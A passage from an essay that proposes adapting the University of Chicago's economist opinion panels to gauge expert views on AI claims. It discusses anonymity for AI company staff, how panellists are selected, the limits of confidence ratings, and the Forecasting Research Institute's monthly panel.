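Economists already have something similar. For more than a decade, the University of Chicago's business school has put short statements about economic policy to standing panels of prominent economists, one in the United States and another in Europe. Members choose an answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or say they are uncertain or have no opinion. They rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. The school publishes every answer by name and shows the results both unweighted and weighted by confidence.

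Anyone can see how many panellists disagreed, were unsure or didn't answer, which a list of signatures doesn't show. The statements are also short, so panellists seldom have to accept a policy to endorse a fact.

The model would need some changes for AI. Senior economics professors can usually disagree with a popular policy in public without fearing for their jobs, but many employees of AI companies can't be sure of that, so their answers would have to be anonymous. The organisers also chose the Chicago panelists for their standing, so the panels are better evidence about leading economists than about the whole profession. And a confidence rating isn't the probability of an event. An economist may be very confident that a tariff will raise prices without saying by how much.

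The Forecasting Research Institute could ask its monthly panel separately about each claim in every new public statement. The Institute recruits its panellists before a statement is drafted, so the drafters could not pick people likely to agree with it.
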